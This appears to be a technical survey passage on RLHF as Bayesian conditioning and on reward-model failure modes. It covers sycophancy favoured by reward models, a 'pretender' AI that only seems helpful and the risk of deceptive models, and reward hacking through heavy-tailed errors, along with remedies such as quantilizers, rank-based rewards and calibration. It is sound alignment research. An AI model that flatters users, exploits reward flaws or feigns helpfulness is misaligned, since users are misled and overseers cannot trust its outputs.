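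Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As N grew, picking the highest-scoring of N samples made the model agree more often on those questions and less often on the rest. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so the percentages may differ for responses it would write without that instruction, but the best-of-N results were in the predicted direction.

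They also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. It subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response with the trait whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. In the example, this would hold flattery at 5 per cent, and ten verdicts would then produce 95 per cent truthful answers. The corrected distribution is still tilted, but it is no longer conditioned on approval. The correction also depends on the reference model, which a likelihood should not do, and it requires a detector for flattery. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, and they warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may reinforce responses that the detector misclassifies.

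### Conditioning a predictor

A pretrained language model predicts text by many kinds of author. One influential view holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works by narrowing down which text, or which author, the model is predicting. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues examine this view, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a series based on their paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). While a prompt can condition the model on particular words, a reward can condition it on a description, such as "some text that meets these criteria". They cite Korbak and colleagues' result as a reason to expect this conditioning from training with a KL penalty, where β sets the strength of the update.

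It can be hard to tell which condition the model has learned. A reward of 1 when a cat is in a simulated camera frame corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for helpfulness might teach the model to predict a very helpful AI or "an AI pretending to be helpful". If both would earn the same rewards in training, the rewards cannot be used to determine which one the model has learned to predict.

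In Bayesian terms, the likelihoods are equal, so the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that a model initially gives 99 per cent probability to a helpful author and 1 per cent to a pretender. If annotators approve both authors' responses equally often, the pretender's probability stays at 1 per cent after any number of approvals. If they instead approve 95 per cent of the pretender's responses and 80 per cent of the helpful author's, ten approvals raise the pretender's probability to about 5 per cent.

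The theorem about the tilted distribution gives the best distribution for each prompt from the rewards on that prompt. On prompts outside the training set, the model's behavior depends on how its weights generalise, and a helpful author and a pretender may act very differently there. Hubinger and colleagues recommend making the condition as explicit as possible by asking people for the probability that an output has a stated property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits how far the update can go. Even when the property is stated explicitly, people can still be fooled about whether an output has it.

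Training may not produce such a conditional. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the hypothesis that it does "plausible, but uncertain" and names "some sort of agent" as the alternative. An agent that seeks approval could write the same text in training as a predictor conditioned on approval. So even if the model's outputs matched the tilted distribution exactly, they would not establish whether a predictor or an agent produced them. If the hypothesis is false, the paper argues, developers lose a main reason to expect that RLHF will not produce deceptive models.

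Hubinger and colleagues treat the loss of variety after RLHF as evidence that trained models depart from the Bayesian ideal. This evidence is weak, because at a small β the ideal distribution may itself have little variety. Some alignment researchers also question whether a conditional of the reference model is worth having. They want the model to give the response that looks best, and they value the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. On that view, a developer who wants varied responses should reward variety. The disagreement depends partly on how good feedback can become. If people will never be able to judge some answers reliably, staying near text that people wrote is valuable in itself.

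### When rare scores take over

Conditioning on a real event can multiply a response's probability by at most one divided by the event's probability. If 1 per cent of the reference model's responses pass a test, conditioning on passing can make a response at most 100 times as likely. Exponentiated rewards have no such limit unless the rewards are bounded.

A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Z(x) is then infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true utility V and an error X. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. When V is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference model.

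The proof uses a policy that shifts a tiny amount of probability to responses with extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference model, so rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 100 points of average reward with a divergence of only 0.003, even though the other 9,999 responses are no better than before. If the chance of a reward above t were instead exp(−t), which is light-tailed, gaining 100 points would require a divergence of at least about 95.

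When V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, lowering β makes utility grow without bound. Independence and light tails both matter. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses, and noisy but correct on average for mediocre ones. V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and affects only responses with V between −1 and 1. About one response in a billion has a true utility above 6, but roughly one in a thousand is a mediocre response that scores above 6. Selecting for extreme scores therefore selects mediocre responses.

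The same problem can arise without the exponential. Kwa and colleagues also condition directly on the reward exceeding a threshold, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. If the error X is independent of the utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises. A very high score is then much stronger evidence of a large error than of an excellent response. If V and X were instead normal with equal variances, half of any excess score would, on average, reflect higher utility.

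Any limit on response length keeps Z(x) finite, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, but rare responses can still dominate it. Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward and scores 3, while every other response scores 1. The flaw hardly matters at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the tilted model exploits it 99.8 per cent of the time.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha on random text, and Starling also on text written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for high-scoring text and found nothing dangerous. Producing the best result 1 per cent of the time would raise Starling's average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in earlier experiments that true quality falls when training pushes a learned reward too far. Kwa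 and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, a case their guarantee for light tails does not cover. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and reward models have changed since 2024.

Clipping the reward keeps Z(x) bounded, but it introduces an error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because a clipped reward scores a large loss and a ruinous one the same. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the same result, suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become, as quantilizers do. A quantilizer samples at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of the reference model's responses by score. This makes any response at most 100 times more likely, so the one-in-a-million flaw appears, on average, in at most one of every 10,000 responses. The resulting distribution is still a posterior, conditioned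 on the event "this response scores in the top 1 per cent", but it does not use the exponential of the reward.

### Ranks instead of scores

One remedy for exaggerated scores is to use only their order. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) replaces each reward with a "calibrated reward", the chance that the response outscores a fresh one from the reference model, counting ties as half. QRPO uses the same quantile.

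Calling this reward "calibrated" overstates what the method does, because the number only ranks a response against the model's other attempts, whereas a calibrated forecast matches how often an event happens. If the reward model scores flattering answers above truthful ones, the flattering answers will also get higher ranks. The researchers estimate each rank from 100 responses, and their error bound guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, only that every estimate is within 0.14 of the true value.

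Balashankar and colleagues mainly aim to train a model for the way developers will use it. If a developer will draw four responses and keep the best, a model that is often mediocre but sometimes excellent may be more useful than a consistent one. They prove that for any such procedure, some transformed reward makes the standard objective give the best policy. For best-of-four, a good transformation of the calibrated reward u is exp(10u), which gives large rewards only to the highest-scoring responses. A good transformation for defending against an attacker who draws four responses and keeps the most harmful is −exp(−10u), which mainly penalises the lowest-scoring responses.

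They tested this with PaLM 2 models on dialogue and summarisation. Compared with the best rival method, their method raised best-of-four win rates by up to 3 percentage points for helpfulness and 8 for summaries, and raised the worst-of-four win rate for harmlessness by up to 5. A larger reward model, which matched human preferences about 77 per cent of the time, judged the responses.

InfAlign's solution always has the tilted form, but it can be read as a posterior only for some transformations, such as log u, which works like the logarithm of the quantile in QRPO. With exp(10u), the tilting factor is the exponential of an exponential. It is chosen for its effect after selection and is not the probability of any event the method identifies.

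In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) find a similar result for verifiers. When the goal is at least one success in k attempts, the best policy is still a tilted distribution, but each prompt has its own temperature, β/(k · (1−p)^(k−1)), where p is the success rate after training. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the temperature is 0.034 on a prompt with p = 0.1 and 25 on one with p = 0.9. The verifier is equally reliable on both prompts, so the temperatures differ because improvement is worth more on the first prompt, not because the evidence there is stronger.

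In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) ask whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare responses. If only the order is real, an error of 0.5 in the reward has no meaning, so they measure a reward model by how often it gets comparisons wrong. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is an optimal way to win comparisons. Best-of-N also limits the damage from rare flaws, because it makes no response more than N times as likely as the original model does. With a very large N it can still favour bad responses that the reward model overrates, so they propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

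### Softening the exponential

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, keep the scores but change how strongly they count. Their method draws N responses from the reference model and selects one at random, with weights

[1 + (α−1) · r/β]^(1/(α−1)),

where r is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the familiar exp(r/β). At α = 2 it is 1 + r/β, which grows only in a straight line. This corresponds to replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. At β = 0.1, raising a score from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the weight by 148 with the exponential, by 2.9 at α = 1.5 and by 1.8 at α = 2.

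The method sets α for each prompt based on how the highest scores are distributed. If many responses score near the maximum, it moves α towards 2, because strong selection would gain little and mostly pick out errors. If high scores are rare, it moves α towards 1 to find them. Hsu and colleagues call the case with many high scores heavy-tailed, but this differs from the unbounded rewards that Kwa and colleagues study.

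In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples, exponential weighting and best-of-N typically improved accuracy at first and then lowered it as the number of samples grew. Straight-line weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than straight-line weighting without the later fall. Its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and the formula that turns the estimate into α is a heuristic. The method also uses only the reward model's scores, so it cannot directly distinguish a rare excellent response from a rare mistake.

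Best-of-Tails departs from the posterior obtained by treating r/β as a log-likelihood. But if r is itself a success probability, weighting by r gives the exact Bayesian posterior, and the straight-line rule approximates it when β is small. In the approval example, weighting by the probability of approval gives 38 per cent truthful and 22 per cent flattering answers, while weighting by the exponential of that probability divided by 0.1 gives 31 per cent truthful and 69 per cent flattering. For a single verdict, the supposedly pessimistic straight-line rule is therefore closer to the correct posterior than the exponential rule.

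### Learning how far to trust each score

Ranks and softer weights limit the influence of a bad reward without finding out how bad it is. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, measure this with a small set of examples whose correct scores are known. They begin with the distribution

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^a · exp(w · r(x,y)),

where w plays the part of 1/β and a sharpens or flattens the reference model. At a = 0 the reference model has no influence. They then extend the formula to a weighted product of several language models and reward models, and adjust the weights to maximise the true score on 200 examples.

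One test used multiple-choice science questions. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4 per cent correctly when sampled, and the researchers paired it with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. The best w was negative when the reward model was right less than about 40 per cent of the time. This agrees with Bayes' rule. If a judge is right only 30 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a favourable verdict should lower the odds that an answer is correct, multiplying them by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

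The other test pooled four small language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers, and the pool chose among them. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model writing the answers | Single sample | Best uncalibrated selection | Calibrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

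Much of the improvement for the weaker models probably came from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, which received the largest weight in every pool. Calibration added 1 to 3 points over the best uncalibrated selection for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest.

The theory behind the method also explains why many judges may be little better than one. Suppose each judge's scores are normally distributed and pick the right one of two answers 69 per cent of the time. Ten independent judges together are right 94 per cent of the time. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are right only 75 per cent of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 76 per cent.

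Tempering changes the posterior reading because Bayes' rule counts the prior exactly once, and any setting other than a = 1 counts it more or less than once. The weights are chosen to maximise the true score, which may favour a sharper distribution than the evidence warrants. Still, the calibration step adds a measured connection between the score and the event the developer cares about, which the tilted distribution lacks.

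How much this helps depends on what the scores can distinguish. In the approval example, suppose the developer checks some answers for truth and adjusts only the weight on log-approval. The best weight is about 2.4 (β = 0.42), which yields 55 per cent truthful answers instead of the 26 per cent at β = 0.1. A higher share requires a second score that separates truth from flattery, because a positive weight on approval favours flattery over truth and a negative one favours answers that are neither.
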